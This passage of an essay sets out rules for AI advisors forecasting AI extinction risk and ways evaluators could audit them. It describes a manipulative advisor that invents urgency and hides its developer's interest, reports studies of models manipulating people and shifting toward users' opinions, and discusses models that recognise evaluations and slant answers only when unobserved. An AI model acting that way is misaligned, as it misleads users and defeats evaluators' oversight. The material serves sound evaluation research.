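Rule 7 limits how far an advisor may move a listener's estimate. Suppose a trustee starts at 0.2% and the advisor's own estimate is 2%. If the trustee ends at 1%, the advisor has done nothing wrong. If the advisor notices that the trustee has ended at 15%, it must say that this is far higher than its own estimate. It would need to correct even a final figure of 3.9%.

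The rule is meant only to limit the changes that the advisor causes. Read literally, it might also oblige the advisor to keep arguing until the trustee reached 2%, but a trustee who has understood the evidence may stay at 0.5%.

Nobody knows exactly which credence the evidence supports, so in practice Rule 7 relies on the advisor's own estimate. The rule cannot stop a badly mistaken advisor from misleading its listeners, though the spread of opinion and the opposing case give them some protection. It does stop an advisor from leaving people with a belief the advisor does not share. The advisor can follow the rule without knowing the future, by asking for the trustee's estimate at the end and commenting on it.

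After the conversation, the trustee can watch for the near-term signs in rule 8. A sign is useful only if it is more likely on one view of the risk than on another. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. If superforecasters are still much less worried than experts about extinction, such an event would do little to show which group is right.

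Rapid AI progress by 2030 would be a better indicator of the risk of catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant that year.

An AI advisor that says "Sign the five-year grant this month, before it's too late" breaks the second half of rule 8. It may point out that waiting can be irreversible too, since money that arrives in 2032 may come too late to prevent a catastrophe in 2031, and it may estimate the harm a delay would cause. It should not invent a deadline or keep repeating the recommendation. *Credible LLMs* (2025) distinguishes between advice that gives relevant reasons from one field and advice that aims at conclusive reasons for acting, which has to consider everything that matters for the person's good.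 An advisor that knows little about the foundation's other duties can offer only the first kind.

### Where the rules conflict

Rule 4 could produce false balance if the advisor presented an opposing case for everything. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to recognize when scientists have reached a firm consensus despite a vocal fringe, and to explain why a debate exists where there is one. The advisor can apply this separately to each part of its answer. A forecast of extinction needs an opposing case, but the fact that AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 does not. For claims between these two, the advisor can give each view space according to the evidence and the number of informed people who hold it.

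Counting informed people is difficult when it is unclear who is informed, as it was with the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The advisor should therefore say whose opinions it is reporting and let the trustee judge how much each group knows.

Completeness conflicts with brevity. Evans and colleagues worry that AI systems might attach caveats to every statement, and that people would ignore them as they do terms of service. They expect users to prefer systems that don't do this, and point out that occasional caveats show more clearly which statements are unusually uncertain. An advisor can follow the proposed standard in a short reply and offer to provide the remaining detail.

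The advisor could tell a trustee who wants only the answer, "About 2%, but that is a weak estimate. Informed people say anything from under 1% to over 10%, nobody can check before you decide, and my maker sells AI." That covers the most important parts of rules 1, 2 and 6 in about thirty words. Marchal and colleagues warn that satisfying people's curiosity quickly can hinder their understanding of the subject. But an unwanted lecture could insult the trustee, so the advisor should offer the reasons once and accept a refusal. If the trustee is about to commit money based on the answer, the short version should also include the opposing case.

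The trustee might instead ask for a one-sided essay to read to the board. People have good uses for such essays, so the advisor can leave out the opposing case. But the board doesn't know what the trustee asked for, so the advisor should state at the top that somebody requested a one-sided argument. Tarsney's record of the prompt and the original output would help if the trustee deleted that line. The advisor still must not invent premises or treat the stakes as evidence. If the trustee then asks what the advisor itself thinks, all eight rules apply again.

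### The trustee's conversation, twice

The trustee asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100 and whether to move the grant budget. In both versions, the advisor's own estimate is 2%. The 2% figure is invented, but the survey results are real.

The first advisor breaks every rule, although several of its sentences are true.

| What the advisor says | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|
| "A researcher asked 241 AI models about this danger, and the typical answer was 10%." | 1 and 2: the question had no date and included disempowerment, and the models probably echo the same sources |
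| "Specialists who studied the question in depth said 20%." | 4: the sceptics in the same project said 0.12% |
| "Research shows that advanced AI will seek power." | 3: this presents a judgement as a finding |
| "Eight billion lives are at stake, so this can't be a small risk." | 5: the stakes are not evidence about the probability |
| "I have no interest in what you decide." | 6: the developer has one |
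| "That sounds about right." (The trustee has just said that they now put the risk at 15%.) | 7: the advisor's own estimate is 2% |
| "Sign the five-year grant this month, because by the time there is proof it will be too late." | 8: it presses for a commitment and names no sign that would change the forecast |

A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the first two sentences. Most of the damage comes from what the advisor left out.

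The second advisor follows the standard.

| What the advisor says | Rule it serves |
|---|---|
| "Nobody will be able to check this forecast before you set your budget." | 1 |
| "I put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 2%, or 1 in 50." | 1 and 2 |
| "The basis for that is weak, because nothing like it has happened before." | 2 |
| "In a 2022 tournament, the typical AI specialist said 3% and the typical superforecaster 0.38%." | 2 |
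| "In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, but that was for the death of over a tenth of humanity, not extinction." | 1 and 2 |
| "You can look up those surveys, but how I weigh them is my judgement." | 3 |
| "The best case for a lower figure is that smaller disasters would make governments act first. The best case for a higher one is that rapid progress would leave them too little time." | 4 |
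| "Extinction would kill everyone alive, which is a reason to take 2% seriously but not to raise it." | 5 |
| "The company that made me sells AI and could gain or lose from either answer, and I may have a slant that I can't detect." | 6 |
| "That is far above my own estimate, and nothing I've told you supports it. What raised it?" (The trustee has again said 15%.) | 7 |
| "If AI matches the best humans at nearly everything by 2030, I would go up to 5%. If it doesn't, I would come down to 1%." | 8 |
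| "A grant that you can review each year would let you respond to that." | 8 |

The trustee can check whether the advisor's three estimates fit together. Today's 2% has to be the average of 5% and 1%, weighted by how likely each result is. That works only if the advisor gives AI a 25% chance of matching the best humans by 2030:

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

If the advisor says 60% when the trustee asks about 2030, at least one of its figures must be wrong. The trustee can discover this during the conversation, although nobody can yet score the forecast.

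The trustee may still prefer the first advisor, who sounds sure and gives a clear instruction. That gives companies a commercial reason not to adopt the standard. The standard also does not stop a company from favouring whichever defensible estimate suits it, since an advisor who estimated 0.5% or 8% could have complied equally well.

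## How an evaluator could audit the standard

An evaluator can run thousands of conversations with an AI advisor, changing one detail at a time, and find patterns that a single user, such as a trustee, would not notice in one conversation. Many of these tests work today because they compare the advisor's answers with each other, or with what listeners believe afterwards, rather than with what happens by 2100.

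### Whether the forecasts fit together

If humanity is extinct by 2050, it is also extinct by 2100, so the probability for 2050 can never be the higher of the two. An evaluator can also check how the two forecasts fit together:

P(by 2100) = P(by 2050) + P(not by 2050) × P(2050 to 2100, if not by 2050)

Suppose an AI advisor gives a 1.5% chance of human extinction by 2050, and a 2% chance of extinction in the following 50 years if humanity survives to 2050. Together, these imply that the chance of extinction by 2100 is 0.015 + 0.985 × 0.02, or about 3.5%. If the advisor says 2% when the evaluator asks about 2100 directly, at least one of its three answers is wrong.

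Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues automated ten checks for logical consistency in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). An AI system writes logically related questions, the forecaster answers each one separately, and the researchers calculate how much a bettor could win from the contradictions. If a forecaster gives both main US parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a bettor could sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

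The models in that study often failed. OpenAI's o1-mini gave badly matched probabilities to an event and its opposite in 58% of the tests that used questions from forecasting sites. Newer systems are still inconsistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches and found that the sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite missed 100% by the equivalent of about 22 percentage points.

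By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models. But its checks compared outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 or above $220,000. Contradictions are probably easier to avoid when related outcomes appear together, so an evaluator should ask related questions in separate conversations. Advisors that combine several models need extra care, because the models may give probabilities that don't fit together. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), different language models gave the three possible results of an election for governor of New York probabilities of 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133%.

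Consistency is some evidence of skill. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that handled conditional probabilities most consistently also tended to have the best Brier scores. The correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. It was lower, at 0.60 and −0.36, for the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Part of the link arises because stronger models are better at both staying consistent and forecasting accurately.

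Making a forecaster more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's contradictions, but its Brier scores did not reliably improve. When Yuan and colleagues had an untrained language model reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts, the contradictions disappeared and the Brier score got 4% worse. When they instead trained a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before adjusting it, the Brier score improved by 9.3% and more than 80% of the inconsistency disappeared.

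The checks also need a stricter threshold for rare catastrophes. Paleka and colleagues count a contradiction as a failure if it is at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. By their formula, an advisor that puts extinction at 2% and survival at 95% would pass, although the second answer implies a 5% risk of extinction. The odds of extinction differ by a factor of about 2.6 between the two answers, which could easily change the trustee's budget.

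Forecasts can pass every check and still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes three of the ten checks. An advisor that gave every catastrophe a probability of zero would also be perfectly consistent, and it would suit a company that wanted to reassure people.

### Whether irrelevant details change the answer

An advisor's forecast for 2100 should stay the same whether the user sounds worried or sceptical, whether the answer is a percentage or a "1 in X" chance, and whether an AI company or a charity is paying. An evaluator can change one of these details, ask again many times in fresh conversations, and compare the average answers in log-odds:

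log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the advisor says 1% to a sceptic and 3% to a worried user. The gap is two percentage points, but the odds have tripled, a difference of 1.12 in log-odds. A move from 50% to 52% is also two points, but only 0.08 in log-odds.

The user's opinion is the hardest of these details to test, because an opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared three versions of each question. One contained no opinion, one said that a named person expected a certain outcome, and one had the user say "I believe" it. A model that treats opinions only as evidence should respond about equally to the last two, since neither gives a reason to think the person is an expert.

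All the models in the main comparison moved further when the opinion was the user's own. The extra shift multiplied the odds by about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2 for the smallest Llama model. If the same shifts applied to a 2% estimate of extinction, Haiku's would raise it to 2.1% and Llama's to 6.1%. The questions were about how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or socially acceptable, so the size of the effect on forecasts for 2100 is unknown. Applying the test to number formats and paying customers is a new proposal with no published results.

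Merely naming the opposite outcome can change a forecast. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. Their score is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

with both probabilities in percent. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones, −5.1 and −7.7.

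The formula alone does not justify Cho and Koshiyama's use of "optimism" for a positive score. The score equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so a model that gives 70% for success and 40% for failure gets the same +10 as one that gives 40% and 70%. A positive score shows that a model gives an outcome a higher probability when the question names it than when the question names the opposite outcome. An advisor with this habit would report a higher risk of extinction to someone who asks about extinction than to someone who asks about survival.

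The optimism bias vanished when the question stated the true probability, but no question about 2100 can state it. Telling GPT-5.4 to correct for optimism lowered its average estimate by only 3.6 points, about a third of its skew.

An invariance test cannot detect a slant that is the same for everyone. For example, training may have taught an advisor to give everyone a low figure that suits its developer, in which case the spread will be zero. A developer could look for such a slant by comparing the model before and after the later stages of training. Cho and Koshiyama made this comparison on similar vignettes and found that later training lowered the skew in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models. The comparison can show that training changed an answer, but not whether the new answer is more accurate.

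### Whether both sides get the same treatment

Rule 4 of the proposed standard requires an advisor to give the strongest opposing case, but the advisor could do so half-heartedly. An evaluator can test for this by asking for the best argument that the risk is above 5%, then for the best argument that it is below 0.5%, and comparing the two answers.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, did this with politics. They gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had an AI judge give one score for how similar the tone and framing were across each pair and another for how much real help the answers gave.

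| Model | Similar tone and framing | Real help |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Both scores matter because a model can look fair on either one alone. A model that hedges equally about everything scores high on framing but gives little help, while one that enthusiastically argues for whatever the user requests is helpful but one-sided each time. An advisor on extinction risk could make the same mistakes by telling everyone that nobody knows or by giving every user the case they wanted to hear.

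Consistency training rewards a model for doing well on both measures. With about 500 training prompts for each, a fairly small model outperformed every leading model in the comparison. This suggests that developers could fix much of the problem with little training data, at least in politics.

With forecasts, one side may have better evidence, a difficulty that the political pairs mostly avoid. If three good studies support a low estimate and one supports a high one, equally confident essays would be misleading. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) offers a way to separate unfair treatment from a justified difference. Han presents each situation with the groups named, then with only their roles described, and then with explicit evidence for or against the explanation. Of 32 sets of questions put to GPT-5.1, 12 seemed to show a bias when only the names changed,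 but the finding became less stable once Han added the other versions.

To test an advisor on forecasts, an evaluator could invent two studies with the same methods and sample size, one pointing to a high risk and the other to a low one. A fair advisor would look equally hard for flaws in both.

These results depend heavily on the judge. Han scored the same GPT-5.1 answers with three different sets of instructions for the AI judge. Naming the groups produced the largest differences under one set and the smallest under the other two. Human readers also disagreed, and a second person who reviewed 20 selected cases broadly supported the first reading in only eight. An evaluator who reports a single fairness score should therefore publish the judge's instructions and some of the answers.

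### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

An evaluator can also score forecasters against each other, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. The simplest method, which economists call output agreement, rewards people for giving the same answer as somebody else. But it can reward experts for giving a wrong answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine, so an expert rewarded for agreement does better to say Florida.

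Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its questions about 2100, is meant to reduce this problem by rewarding forecasters more when their group's median is close to another group's. A median is usually more accurate than one person's guess, so forecasters who expect the other group to be well informed have a reason to work out the truth.

Lehmann describes a randomised trial of the idea by Karger and colleagues (2021), in which 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten tasks. Those who earned more by predicting superforecasters' answers were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive for accuracy. In a second study, the researchers used the method to estimate how many Covid-19 deaths various policies would prevent, a causal question that nobody can settle by waiting.

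The trial is encouraging, but it may show only that people try harder when they expect someone who knows more to score them. Its reference group was made up of proven forecasters, but no group has a comparable record on extinction. Using experts as the reference group would also set a very different target from using superforecasters.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, can reward an expert who disagrees with the majority. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. Part of their score is

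ln(share who gave the answer / average share that people predicted)

where the average is a geometric one. The rest rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers. Suppose 30% of respondents say Maine, but people predicted on average that only 10% would. Everyone who said Maine scores ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.10. If 70% say Florida and people predicted 90%, those who said Florida score −0.25.

This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who hold an opinion therefore expect it to be more common than others expect, so it usually turns out to be more common than the average prediction. Under Prelec's assumptions, which include a large group with the same starting beliefs, each person does best by being honest if everyone else is honest.

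Srinivasan and colleagues propose a market that settles itself. Forecasters take turns, each seeing all the earlier forecasts, and after every turn there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast closer to the final one:

payment = r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the previous forecast, q is the new one and r is the final one. If someone raises the forecast from 1% to 3% and the market closes at 3%, they receive 0.013. If it closes at 1%, they lose 0.009. The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecast, so their answer is a reasonable substitute for the truth, provided each person contributed separate evidence.

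AI systems are unlikely to meet that condition. Suppose an advisor's own analysis points to 2%, but the other models all rely on the same sources, so it expects the market to close at 10%, the median in Kauk's survey of language models. The advisor would earn 0.084 by raising the forecast from 2% to 10% and nothing by leaving it at 2%. The truth serum can fail in a similar way, because a mistake that many models share may also be more common than they predict.

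Kong and Schoenebeck explain why shared shortcuts are damaging when a scheme rewards agreement. Students who grade each other's essays will agree more often about grammar than about the quality of the ideas, so such a scheme may reward them for checking only the grammar. For a forecast about 2100, the equivalent shortcut is to repeat the median of a well-known survey.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and does not yet recommend using them for real decisions, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. One reason is that most people cannot understand the rules. That may matter less for AI systems, but training models on such scores could make them agree with one another even more. Disagreement between models is still a useful warning that at least one is wrong.

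### Counting manipulative tactics

An evaluator could also read an advisor's conversations and count the tactics that the standard forbids, such as false urgency. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether such counts predict how much people are persuaded. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants read cards with one-sided information, and others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive anyone in the other.

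In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight tactics when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. But the two versions had statistically indistinguishable effects on people's opinions and actions, and both were more effective than the cards on most measures.

The results differed on other subjects. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards. On health, the version not instructed to manipulate was worse at this than the cards. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an evaluator cannot assume that results for one subject in one country will hold for others.

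People were less likely to move in the model's direction after it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to after it attacked other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

Counting tactics is still worthwhile, because false urgency is unfair to the trustee even if it fails to persuade. But a low count does not show that listeners leave with a reasonable estimate, so the evaluator also has to measure their estimates after the conversation.

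The count is also uncertain because an AI judge made it, and Akbulut and colleagues had validated that judge only for conversations about public policy. None of the eight tactics covers paltering, so an advisor that misled people only with true statements could score zero.

### Setting a second AI against the advisor

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. It could help an evaluator because a second AI would have a strong incentive to point out a study the advisor had omitted. Earlier experiments found that debate can help judges who lack expertise or information.

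In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested how easily style could mislead debate judges. They wrote 68 AI debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts. In most debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to its first impression of the case.

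Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved their verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which of the four techniques worked. It may also overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

Speaking order had a larger effect. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge and found that the second speaker had the advantage. An evaluator should therefore run each debate in both orders, or have both sides write at the same time.

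Among judges who explained their verdict, those who mentioned physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This does not prove that telling judges to look for evidence would help, but that instruction would be easy to try. For a forecast about 2100, judges could decide whether a cited study exists and supports the claim, and leave the final probability out of the verdict.

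Carro and colleagues studied questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas but also contentious questions such as "Is Artificial General Intelligence a threat to humanity?" The researchers first recorded which view each model expressed consistently across different wordings of a question. Models were more persuasive when they argued for that view. But when they could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favour.

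The first finding might help expose an advisor that argues against its own estimate, but it gives no protection if the advisor and its opponent share a mistaken view, since debate would then favour that view. Debate would also work poorly for honest disagreements like the one between experts and superforecasters.

### Two proposed tests

The following two tests are new proposals, and neither has published results. They would measure how an advisor affects its listeners, which most of the checks on an advisor's answers cannot do.

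The first compares the listener's final estimate with the advisor's own, and so tests rule 7.

1. Ask the advisor for its estimate in many fresh conversations, with nobody to persuade. Suppose the median is 4%.
2. Ask listeners for their estimates, let them discuss the question with the advisor, and ask again.
3. Give a randomly chosen comparison group a plain page with the advisor's estimate and the same facts.
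4. Compare both groups' final estimates with the advisor's 4%.

Suppose the listeners who had a conversation typically finish at 15%, while those who read the page finish at 4%. The odds are 3 to 17 in the first group and 1 to 24 in the second, a difference of a factor of 4.2. Both groups had the same facts, so something about the conversation moved people far beyond what the advisor itself concluded from those facts.

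A gap that large would be easy to detect. If listeners' final estimates have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, a test with about 30 listeners in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Detecting a 1.5-fold difference in odds would take nearly 400 in each group.

The evaluator should look at individuals as well as averages. If half the listeners come away believing the probability is 1% and half believing it is 14%, their log-odds average is equivalent to 3.9%, which looks almost perfect although everyone is far from 4%. The evaluator should also collect answers both as percentages and as "1 in X" chances.

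Neither rule 7 nor the test can detect an error in the advisor's own estimate. If training has raised that estimate to 15% and listeners finish at 15%, there will be no gap between their estimate and the advisor's.

The second test uses the same style of argument on questions that resolve within a few months. Listeners give a probability, talk with the advisor, and give another. When the answer arrives, the evaluator calculates the change in their Brier scores:

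change = (final probability − outcome)² − (first probability − outcome)²

A negative average means that the conversations made people more accurate. But a well-informed advisor might achieve this despite arguing badly, so the test needs a group that receives only its probability and a list of facts. Suppose these are the average scores:

| What listeners received | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.22 |
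| The advisor's probability and a list of facts | 0.17 |
| A full conversation | 0.20 |

The advisor's information improved people's forecasts by 0.05, but its way of arguing then reversed 0.03 of that gain. An evaluator who looked only at the first and last rows would see a net gain of 0.02 and conclude that the conversation had helped.

This test needs many questions as well as many people, because a thousand listeners who forecast one election still provide only one outcome. The questions should resemble the forecast for 2100 as closely as possible, so they should be ones on which there is little direct evidence and experts disagree.

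The weakest step in the audit is generalizing from short-range questions to forecasts about 2100. An advisor's style that helps people interpret plentiful evidence about next month's inflation could mislead them when the evidence is thin. A bad result on short-range questions is therefore more informative than a good one, because there is little reason to trust a style on distant forecasts if it makes people less accurate about events they can check.

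### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that an advisor behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Language models can sometimes recognise an evaluation, and an audit offers many clues, such as a user with no history who asks oddly precise questions. Suppose an advisor slants 20% of its answers in ordinary use but none when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of tests, the evaluator will find a slant in only 1% of answers.

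An advisor can tell from the date in a forecasting question whether anybody will score its answer, so it can treat short-range and long-range questions differently without recognising a test. If training rewards accuracy on questions with known answers and human approval on the rest, it could make the advisor more careful with the forecasts that somebody will score, even if the advisor has no plan to deceive. The short-range test is therefore especially likely to overstate how careful the advisor is with long-range forecasts.

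Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by taking real conversations, with the users' permission, and changing one detail, such as the user's opinion. In half of the conversations, they can also tell the advisor that someone will check its answer, and see whether its estimate or tone changes. Paleka and colleagues suggest having another AI search for consistency checks that a forecaster is likely to fail, which would be harder to prepare for than a fixed list.

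The developer has the best access to real conversations but also a stake in the result. An outside evaluator would need access to the version the public uses, including any hidden instructions, and would have to repeat the tests after each update.
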